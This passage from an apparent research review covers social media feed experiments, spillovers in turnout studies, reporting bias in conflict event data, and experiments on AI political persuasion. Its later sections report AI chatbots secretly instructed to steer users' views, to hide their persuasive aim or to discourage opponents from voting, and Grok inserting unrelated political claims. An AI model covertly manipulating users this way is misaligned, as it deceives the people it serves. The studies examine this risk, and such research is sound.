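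The finding about attitudes is harder to correct, because nobody in the experiment used the ordinary feed after the election. That feed may or may not have polarized people more than the emergency one did. In Holland's notation, the paper estimated an effect with the emergency feed as *c*, while much of the public discussion treated it as an effect relative to Facebook in a normal month. Meta reversed the emergency changes in March 2021.

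Meta stood by Clegg's statement and replied that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time and had no control over the paper's conclusions. According to Graham (2024), in *Is big tech harming society?*, the researchers acknowledged that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but insisted that the results still held. They had warned in the original paper that a different alternative to the standard feed might have produced different results, but that caveat does not cover changes to the standard feed itself. In a later response, *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, critics object that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, so readers could not have known how unusual the control feed was.

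The journal *Science*, which had published the paper, ran the criticism along with an editorial by two of its editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Thorp explained in a Wall Street Journal report that another election was coming and that people who cited the paper should know of the concerns (excerpted in Slashdot, *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*).

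Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but the comparison applied to a few exceptional weeks. The deactivation experiment largely avoided this problem because its accounts came back just as the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured was beginning. Researchers can limit the problem, which would also arise if a company updated a chatbot in the middle of a trial, by recording what the control group sees and asking the company for a dated list of changes.

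Researchers have also begun to run feed experiments without a platform's help. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, welcome this because companies rarely cooperate. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party changed how polarized their feelings were. This suggests that the feed can matter when an experiment targets one kind of content directly, unlike a switch to a chronological feed, which changes many things at once. Working without the platform can also limit who takes part. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) relied on a browser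 extension that participants kept for months, so it recruited only people who used Chrome on a computer and did at least 30 percent of their social media browsing there.

### One person leaves and the network stays

In all of these experiments, the platform kept running as usual for everyone else. Some commentators concluded that the Meta studies "rule out" moderate effects on polarization and extremism. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disagree, because the studies measured effects on individuals, while polarization and unrest arise from how people interact.

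Suppose a town has 100 workplaces of ten people each, and three people in each workplace use a social network. An activist posts the time and place of a march. Every user sees the post and tells all their colleagues, and a fifth of the people who hear about the march join it, making a crowd of 200. Now suppose researchers had paid one user in each workplace to leave the network before the post. Those who left would still hear the news from the two remaining users and be as likely to march as before, so the measured effect would be zero, whichever user the researchers picked. But without the network nobody would have heard about the march, so the network's collective effect is all 200 marchers.

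A small experiment can also overstate the network's total effect. Suppose 1,000 residents want to attend a council hearing about a disputed road, in a hall with 100 seats. Half of them use the network, where word spreads as soon as booking opens, so users take every seat. Each user has a 20 percent chance of attending, and a user who leaves the network has none. A small experiment would therefore find that the network raises a user's chance of attending by 20 percentage points. Without the network, however, the hall would still be full, with a different mix of residents, so the network has no effect on total attendance.

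The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on whether another person receives the treatment, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Both examples violate it. In the first, the leavers get the network's benefit secondhand, which is a spillover. In the second, the leavers' seats go to other users, some of them in the control group, so the gap between the groups looks like a gain for the town.

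### Votes that spread between friends

Facebook's experiments with turnout messages measured spillovers directly. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) studied a message, shown on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, that encouraged people to vote and let them tell their friends they had voted. They matched 6 million users to public voting records and estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it. The indirect effect came only through close friends who interacted often on Facebook.

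*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2012 replication, which matched about 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08 percent among people assigned to get both a banner at the top of the page and posts in their feed about friends who had voted, and 73.91 percent among people assigned to get neither. The difference of 0.17 percentage points could have been due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 made the estimate more precise and raised it to 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

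Each close friend who received the banner raised a person's chance of voting by a further 0.10 percentage points. People had about five close friends each, so there were about two indirect votes for every direct one (5 × 0.10 / 0.24). The treatment reached 14.5 million people with matched records, and those records covered 40 percent of registered voters. The direct effect was therefore about 90,000 votes (0.0024 × 14.5 million / 0.40), and the indirect effect was about 180,000. Both totals are uncertain, since sampling error alone gives the direct effect a confidence interval of about 11,000 to 160,000 votes.

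A simple comparison with the control group misses most of this effect. Because 98 percent of users received the banner, nearly everyone in the control group had friends who saw it. Having five such friends raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.5 percentage points, twice the 0.24 points that the person missed by not getting the message. The control group therefore doesn't show what would have happened if Facebook had sent nothing.

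In the 2012 experiment, some people in the banner group got a phone notification, which prompted some of them to open Facebook. The people who logged in therefore differed between groups, so Jones and colleagues calculated an intent-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone by assigned group, whether or not they logged in.

### When people react to the expected crowd

Friends can also influence each other through their expectations about who will march. In the first Hong Kong experiment described earlier, students became less likely to march after learning that more of their classmates planned to go than they had thought. A tool that brings out extra marchers may therefore lead others to stay home because they think the protest doesn't need them.

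Let *d* be the tool's effect on a person's chance of marching when that person's expectations of others stay the same. Let *b* be the change in the person's chance for each extra point of turnout they expect. If people expect the right turnout, the total change *T* satisfies T = d + bT, so

T = d / (1 − b).

Suppose d is 10 percentage points. If people hold back when they expect a crowd, as in Hong Kong, b might be −0.25, and giving everyone the tool would raise turnout by 8 points. If they prefer to join a crowd, b might be 0.5, and turnout would rise by 20 points. An experiment that gives or removes access for a few people leaves the expected crowd unchanged, so it measures 10 points in both cases. As b approaches 1, the formula gives ever larger effects, and whether a protest grows may depend on reaching a critical mass.

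The second Hong Kong experiment varied the share of students in each group who were offered money to march, and the lasting effect appeared mainly in groups where at least half received the offer. If the researchers had made the offer to only one or two students in each group, they might have concluded that marching once does not make students more likely to march again.

Researchers can copy that design by treating whole clusters of friends, or by varying the share of each cluster that receives the treatment. In the march example, paying all three users in half of the workplaces to leave would cut turnout from those workplaces from 100 people to zero, an effect that did not show up when individuals were paid separately. In a real city the clusters overlap, because colleagues have friends and relatives elsewhere who would pass on the news. The measured effect would then fall between zero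 and the full 200 marchers, depending on how much news still reached the disconnected workplaces.

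## Measuring the outcome: protest, violence and political action

Every design described so far, including a randomized experiment, needs a measure of the outcome, and an error in that measure can create a false effect or hide a real one. If newspapers miss half of all riots everywhere, a researcher who relies on them will undercount riots but can still tell whether one region has twice as many as another. The comparison becomes misleading when the technology changes the share of riots that newspapers miss, which is called reporting bias. Randomly choosing which towns get phones would not remove this bias, because the phones would also help journalists hear about riots in those towns.

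### How a riot enters a database

Many studies of unrest take their counts from databases that researchers compile from published reports. Staff at ACLED, the database Fertig used for Myanmar, review thousands of sources every week. According to ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023), these include newspapers and broadcasters, reports by human rights and aid groups, records from local partner organizations, and selected accounts on services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. For each event, the staff record the date, place, groups involved, type of event and number of reported deaths.

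The coding rules affect what a study can find. ACLED counts a demonstration if at least three people gather in person for a shared cause, so a vigil of five and a march of half a million each count as one event. If the same groups clash several times in one place on one day, the staff usually enter a single event, and they record a peaceful march that turns violent as one riot. When reports disagree about deaths, they enter the most conservative figure, and when no report gives a figure, they enter zero, so a zero doesn't always mean that nobody died. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records political crowds in the United States, has no minimum size and includes protests by one person, so the two databases can give different numbers of protests for the same city and month.

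News coverage is also uneven. International media favor large or sensational events, and their reporters avoid some dangerous areas, while social media posts come mostly from cities. ACLED therefore prefers local sources. But adding a local newspaper can increase the number of recorded events from that year on, which would look like a wave of unrest. To prevent this, the staff also record events from the newspaper's older reports.

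### Do mobile phones increase violence or reports of it?

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometers across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with organized violence in 2008. They argued that phones help armed groups coordinate attacks and keep their members from free riding. Their violence data came from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose staff compile deadly incidents largely from news reports. In a square with average characteristics and no coverage, the chance of a violent event was about 1 percent. Coverage raised that chance by about half a percentage point, or 50 percent, in the basic model and by one to three points in others.

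Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite in Iraq, where new mobile phone coverage reduced attacks by about 40 percent of the average level. They used the opening dates of 2,416 phone masts from 2004 to 2009 and military records of 168,730 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces. They compared the change in attacks after a mast brought a signal to a new area with the change after a mast only added capacity where people already had a signal. They attribute the reduction to civilians being able to pass on tips without meeting a soldier and the army being able to track insurgents' calls.

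Both results could be right, because many African governments lacked the means to act on such information. But the studies also relied on different observers. Soldiers record an attack on their own unit whether or not the nearest village has a phone signal, while a journalist in the capital may hear of an attack only if someone near it can call.

Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this explanation in Afghanistan by checking which attacks in a military log of almost all insurgent attacks had appeared in the international news. Attacks in places with phone coverage were more likely to have made the news. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when only the attacks in the news were counted, but it had no effect in the full log. Dafoe and Lyall (2015), in *From cell phones to conflict?*, cite another comparison by Weidmann in which only about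 30 percent of fatal insurgent attacks had made the news.

To see how the bias arises, suppose 100 attacks occur in districts with phone coverage and 100 in otherwise similar districts without it, so phone coverage has no effect on violence. In each group, 20 attacks are deadly enough that the news reports them either way, and the other 80 are small. The news reports 10 percent of the small attacks in districts without phone coverage and 45 percent in districts with it.

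| | Without coverage | With coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Large attacks in the news | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Small attacks in the news | 8 of 80 | 36 of 80 |
| All attacks in the news | 28 | 56 |
| Attacks that happened | 100 | 100 |

Phones have doubled reporting, and a researcher who saw only the news would conclude that they had doubled violence. In general,

recorded ratio = true ratio × reporting ratio,

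where each ratio compares places that have the technology with places that do not. Here 2 = 1 × 2. The same bias can turn a fall into a rise. If phones had cut attacks by 40 percent, as in Iraq, and doubled the share that reached the news, recorded attacks would have gone up by 20 percent (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

In the example, the apparent effect of phones is large for small attacks and zero for large ones. Weidmann used this pattern as a test that needs no military log, and applied it to the African data. The estimated effect of phones was smaller for deadlier events, and Weidmann concluded that reporting bias may account for much of Pierskalla and Hollenbach's result. The test is not conclusive, because phones might in fact help more with small ambushes than with large battles.

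Pierskalla and Hollenbach had anticipated the objection. They pointed out that their data covered only deadly events, which journalists are less likely to miss, and drew on local as well as international sources. They also recorded only whether a square had any violence, not how much. This helps in squares with many attacks, but not in a square with only one. If a square has ten attacks and each has a 30 percent chance of reaching the news, the chance that at least one does is 97 percent.

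Their evidence from remote areas counts against reporting bias. The bias should be worst far from the capital, where journalists have few other ways to learn of an attack, but the effect of phones was weaker there. However, Bailard studied ethnic groups in a wider set of countries and found a stronger link between phones and violence in rural areas, which Dafoe and Lyall read as a sign of reporting bias.

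Pierskalla and Hollenbach also used an instrumental variable, the quality of each country's regulation, which affects how far phone companies extend their networks. This could deal with confounding, but it can't correct reporting bias, because a mast built as a result of good regulation still makes it easier for journalists to report violence. The estimated effect with this instrument was also 18 to 29 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 3.3 percent of squares had any violence.

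The dispute remains unsettled. In a reply to Weidmann, Hollenbach and Pierskalla repeated the severity test with different ways of ranking events by deaths and described their results as "not suggestive of reporting bias". The ranking method matters because many events have the same small death toll, so the order of the ties affects which events count as severe. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence*, a 2017 study of African events, found that reports gave slightly more precise dates where people had access to phones or the internet. But the precision of dates does not measure how many attacks never reached the news. The Afghan evidence that phones increase reporting is strong because it compares the news with a nearly complete record, while it remains uncertain how much of the African effect is real.

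Researchers without a second source can still calculate how large the reporting bias would have to be to explain a result. In Pierskalla and Hollenbach's basic model, phone coverage raised the recorded risk of violence from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. Assuming one attack per violent square, this effect would disappear if phone coverage raised the share of attacks reported in the news by half, for example from 30 to 45 percent. If phone coverage doubled that share, it would actually have reduced the risk of violence by a quarter.

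### Blackouts that hide violence

Internet shutdowns can keep violence out of the record. Iran's government cut access to the global internet during protests in November 2019. Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes (2020) write in *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* that early counts of the dead were far too low. Amnesty International spent six months identifying more than 304 people whom government forces had killed. Some witnesses deleted their photos and videos for fear of arrest, so this evidence was still missing after internet access returned.

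Suppose security forces kill 100 protesters in a month when the internet works, and human rights groups document 80 of the deaths. The next month the government cuts access, the forces kill 200 people, and the groups can document only 60 of the deaths. Killings have doubled, but documented killings have fallen by a quarter.

Records are likely to be least complete when violence is worst, because a government may cut internet access before it attacks. Dyer and her co-authors studied more than 65,000 lethal attacks on civilians by Syrian government forces between 2013 and 2015, and found signs that the government deliberately limited access during offensives in which its forces killed indiscriminately.

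This bias affects shutdown studies differently depending on what they found. Rydzak and colleagues used ACLED's counts and saw no consistent drop in protest during African shutdowns. If the blackouts hid some protests, the true numbers were higher than those counts, which would strengthen their finding. Fertig's finding that protests fell in Myanmar is more vulnerable, because part of the measured drop could reflect less reporting. ACLED uses local partners in Myanmar to fill gaps in the news, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

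### Counting events or counting people

A study of a technology's effect on protest needs data on turnout as well as the number of events, as Enikolopov and colleagues had for VK. Suppose ten cities each hold a weekly march of 1,000 people, and a new messaging app raises turnout at every march to 3,000. The app brings out 20,000 more people a week, but a study that counts only events would find no change.

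Reliable turnout figures are hard to get. Organizers may exaggerate a crowd's size, opponents may understate it, and many reports give no number (ACLED, 2023). Until July 2026, ACLED's staff copied the source's figure or wording into a column for tags, or entered "no report" if the source gave no crowd size. ACLED then introduced software that sorts reported turnout into five size bands (ACLED, 2026). The bands make protests easier to compare, but if a technology made every crowd a fifth larger, many would stay in the same band.

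Surveys are another way to count participants, and *Liberation Technology* used them alongside its event data. People's answers don't depend on a journalist hearing about the event, so surveys help check for reporting bias. Surveys also have errors, because people forget and some won't admit to protesting under a government that punishes it.

### Opinions and actions

Most experiments on AI and politics measure people's opinions rather than actions such as protest. Some of the researchers who tested AI against elite debaters measured both in a separate paper, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Its two studies included 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both studies. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, protecting trees or pig welfare, each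 with a real petition from a campaigning organization. An AI model then tried to get the person to sign without revealing that this was its aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive the organization's emails and pressed a button. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026, which used newer models and different strategies. The AI also increased donations, as it did in the experiment with charity canvassers, but in the first study the gain was only 8 pence per person, out of bonuses ranging from 50 pence to £4.

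The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. In the first study, telling the AI to use facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the increase in signing was similar (12 points with facts and 13 with other instructions). In the second study, the strategy based on facts was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

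The correlations are weak evidence on their own, because they come from 15 data points in the first study and eight in the second. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The correlations also compare strategies rather than people, so a change of opinion may still lead an individual to sign. The result about facts is more convincing because it appeared in both studies.

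In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who had. This pattern fits the difference between persuasion and mobilization, because someone who already agrees with a cause has little room to become more supportive but may never have acted on it.

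A test that measures only attitudes can therefore miss mobilization. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 people, half of whom already support a cause. One chatbot turns 50 opponents into supporters, none of whom act on their new view. The other changes no opinions but gets 100 existing supporters to sign a petition. An opinion survey would detect the first chatbot's effect but not the second's, although only the second produced political action. For the same reason, AI's lead over debaters in changing opinions may not predict its lead in getting people to act.

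### How far a signature is from a march

Signing a petition takes a minute or so at home, while marching takes longer and carries more risk, and rioting is riskier still. In the first petition study, participants could also do something that took more effort, clicking a button up to 100 times to earn the organization 3 pence per click. The AI increased the average by only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. Clicks and signatures are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot that adds 20 percentage points to petition signing would add as much to turnout at a march.

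Timing and other people's participation also matter. The participants signed minutes after a conversation that the researchers had paid them to have, while a protest may be days away. A signer doesn't need to know whether anyone else will take part, unlike the Hong Kong students deciding whether to march.

Riots are too rare to study with this kind of experiment, even if it were ethical. Suppose one person in 10,000 would join a riot in a given month, and a chatbot doubled that risk. If researchers split 14,779 people evenly between the chatbot and a control group, they would expect 0.7 rioters in the control group and 1.5 in the chatbot group, far too few to distinguish a doubling from chance. Experiments can measure more common steps toward protest, such as registering for a march or attending a meeting. To study rioting itself, researchers need data on many places and years, which are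 again subject to reporting bias.

### How AI may distort the measures

AI could change how much unrest gets recorded, as phones did. It makes local news in many languages easier to read and translate, so database compilers may find more small protests in the same years that AI spreads. Recorded unrest would then rise even if nobody protested more. Compilers can correct for this by running the new tools on old reports as well, just as ACLED goes back through past issues when it adds a newspaper.

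Synthetic posts create a more direct problem for researchers who treat online activity as a sign of political engagement. If one operator uses AI to run 1,000 accounts that call for a protest, the number of posts will rise as if a movement were growing, even though no one has joined it. ACLED is partly protected because its staff use accounts they have vetted and do not collect social media posts in bulk, but a fabricated picture of a riot could still deceive a local newspaper or the owner of a vetted account. Fakes can also make real events harder to document. Amnesty's report on the Iranian killings drew on more than 100 verified videos, and this kind of verification will take longer if convincing fakes are common.

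Most persuasion experiments rely on surveys, and automated answers can distort their results. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a bot check or an attention check, but a bot check may not stop a real participant from pasting later questions into a chatbot. The direction of the error depends on how the software answers. Suppose a message moves real people by 10 points and a fifth of the answers come from software. If the software ignores the message, the measured effect falls to 8 points. If the software goes along with the message and its answers move by 20 points, the measured effect rises to 12 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20).

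Outcomes recorded outside the survey are harder to fake than survey answers, though some are easier to fake than others. An AI agent with an email address could sign an online petition, but it would have much more trouble getting into a head count at a march or the public voting records that researchers used to test the effect of Facebook's turnout messages.

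## From paid conversations to ordinary use of AI

In nearly all the AI persuasion experiments described so far, researchers recruited people and paid them to talk with a chatbot about a subject the researchers chose. The results show how far a chatbot can persuade people who are already talking to it about politics. How much it adds to persuasion in ordinary life also depends on how often people have such conversations.

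### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and the researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out which of these increased the effect.

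| Change | Extra movement of opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main training run | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Second model picks each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. To improve the open models, the researchers had them draft at least 12 replies at every turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose which one to send. This made a model small enough to run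 on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Chatbots were more persuasive when the instructions led them to make more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. But the extra claims were less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors probably did not add to the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

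Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with it. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

The effect a chatbot adds also depends on the baseline. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. A campaign that already sends AI-written messages would gain only 2.9 points by switching to a chatbot, if voters were as willing to chat as to read.

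### Voters in three elections

Campaigns usually find it harder to change people's choice of candidate than their views on a policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections.

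*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that when the chatbots discussed policy, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The shift toward Harris was about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in the two previous presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that new facts had less effect on them.

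The chatbots also made some people more likely to say they would vote. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump AI than after talking to the pro-Harris AI. Harris supporters rated theirs 2.1 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI. These differences came from each AI encouraging its own side's supporters to vote. The researchers had also instructed each AI to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but those people's stated chance of voting did not fall. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to say they would vote after talking to an AI on their own side.

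In some of the Canadian and Polish conversations, Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts. After an ordinary conversation with an AI that backed the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, the share of Canadians who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 points. When the AI was told to avoid facts, the share rose by 2.5 points. A referee called this instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also banned critical thinking and reasoned argument. The AI may therefore have been less persuasive partly because it was told not to reason. The British experiments are clearer evidence that facts matter, because the researchers there added an emphasis on evidence instead of taking reasoning away.

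About a month after the American experiment, Lin and colleagues contacted participants again and estimated that a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. They based this on how much of each person's initial change had lasted. The estimate is precise, but it assumes that changes caused by the chatbot fade at the same rate as changes that would have happened anyway. If everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, about a quarter of the effect would remain. Directly comparing the two randomized groups at follow-up also gave about a quarter, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

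The British evidence on whether persuasion lasts is firmer, at least for policy issues. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

### What the surveys take for granted

Both teams measured the effect of conversations that participants were paid to have. British participants needed only two turns to earn their fee but averaged seven, so people who start such a conversation are often willing to continue. The experiments could not show how many people would start one unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion in the real world.

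A referee of the election study raised a related problem in the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). People who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than other voters. Lin and colleagues agreed and added that campaigns would face a major challenge in getting voters to engage, particularly the other side's supporters. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

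Survey experiments might also understate how persuasive chatbots can be. Participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas many people use the same assistant for months and may come to trust it. Participants in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have put some of them on their guard, and people would get no such warning of a covert attempt.

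### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service to test persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The service could search the web, create images and hold spoken conversations, and participants could bring over a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100.

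For the first four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every person. Another 1,106 had the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

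The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, and to add "one or two sentences making the case for it", or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening arose. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday worries about money and work. They paid each participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

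In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. Those in the open-persuasion group then talked with a chatbot that argued against their view, while the others chatted about autumn. Everyone answered the questions again.

The covert assistant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. To express this in votes, the researchers treated a question about a monthly payment of $1,500 as if it were a ballot measure. The covert assistant would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

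### Exposure and acceptance

A message can persuade people only if they encounter it and accept it. Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the message, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested conversation topics about money on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income, though the assistant had raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

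Some of those mentions hedged instead of arguing the assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this first stage gives the complier effect:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

If rarity explained the whole gap, this figure would be close to 0.36. It is about a fifth of that, so most of the gap must come from what happened after the message arrived. The calculation also assumes that the hedged mentions had no effect. If they did have an effect, each argument's true effect was even smaller.

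Timing explains part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the complier effect was 0.14. The gap then breaks down into three steps.

| Effect on opinion | Standard deviations | Reduction from the row above |
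|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, minutes later | 0.36 | |
| Covert argument, people reached, opening in the past day | 0.14 | 2.6 times |
| Covert argument, everyone reached | 0.07 | 2 times |
| Covert assistant, whole group | 0.034 | 2 times |

By this estimate, weak arguments, fading and rarity each at least halved the effect. The split between weakness and fading is uncertain, because the estimate for people who discuss money the day before a survey is imprecise, and those people may differ from the rest. But other evidence supports both. The sentences that named basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

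The evidence of fading comes from an earlier test on the same service. For about a week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effect on mental health with the assistant, which they had secretly instructed either to argue that the effect is good or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The test also shows that a secret instruction can be effective when users are sure to discuss the relevant subject.

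Velez and colleagues also tested whether larger doses persuade more. They used each person's conversations in the first four weeks to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings received 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.8 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. However, the test was too imprecise to detect the gap expected if persuasion grew in proportion to the dose. The covert group averaged 1.2 such conversations and moved by 0.034, so under that assumption the top and bottom thirds would differ by only about 0.03.

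The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small. The duration of the covert effect is therefore unknown.

### What users noticed

Even though the instruction was restrained, people in the covert group were more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to feel that their assistant was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). All four differences were only just significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they tested.

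The open conversation was far more conspicuous than the covert assistant. Participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than the chat about autumn. But it also persuaded far more. As a rough comparison, perceived intent to persuade divided by effect on opinion is about 3.8 for the covert assistant and 4.3 for the open one. By this measure, the covert assistant was only slightly less conspicuous for the same amount of persuasion.

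Based on what people said they would do, Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried to steer its users could drive some of them away. But the covert group sent about as many messages as the others and reported the same level of trust in the service. The payments probably kept some dissatisfied users from leaving, so the experiment cannot show how many would have left without the payments. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

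### Does the small effect mean a small risk?

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their own design favored the persuader because they picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to use the assistant often, and changed the service midway to create more opportunities to persuade. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent, so an assistant with a covert position on abortion would have had far fewer chances to influence users. The researchers also expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. Similarly, the chatbots in the election study moved Americans much less on Trump and Harris than on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs.

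Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that success in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. But nobody would notice a shift of a point or two in an election without a comparison group, so a lack of visible cases is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

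The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the assistant a deliberately mild instruction and did not train it to be more persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues found can help. A company could also give its chatbot biased sources, and it could steer people on many issues for years through an assistant they had long relied on. Participants in this experiment had used theirs for only four weeks before the persuasion began. The results are also weak evidence about a campaign chatbot that openly takes a side and that voters seek out, because such a conversation would be more like the one that moved opinion by 0.36.

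Velez and colleagues reply that a stronger push would be easier to detect. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press quickly noticed. Outside auditors could also repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for sudden changes in its answers. This argument is reasonable for crude steering, but weaker for an assistant that gives slanted answers only when users bring up politics, because it never has to change the subject. Auditors would have to ask the right questions to detect the slant.

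The experiment is therefore good evidence that quietly adding a few sentences to everyday conversations changes opinions very little, but it does not set an upper limit on what AI persuasion could achieve.

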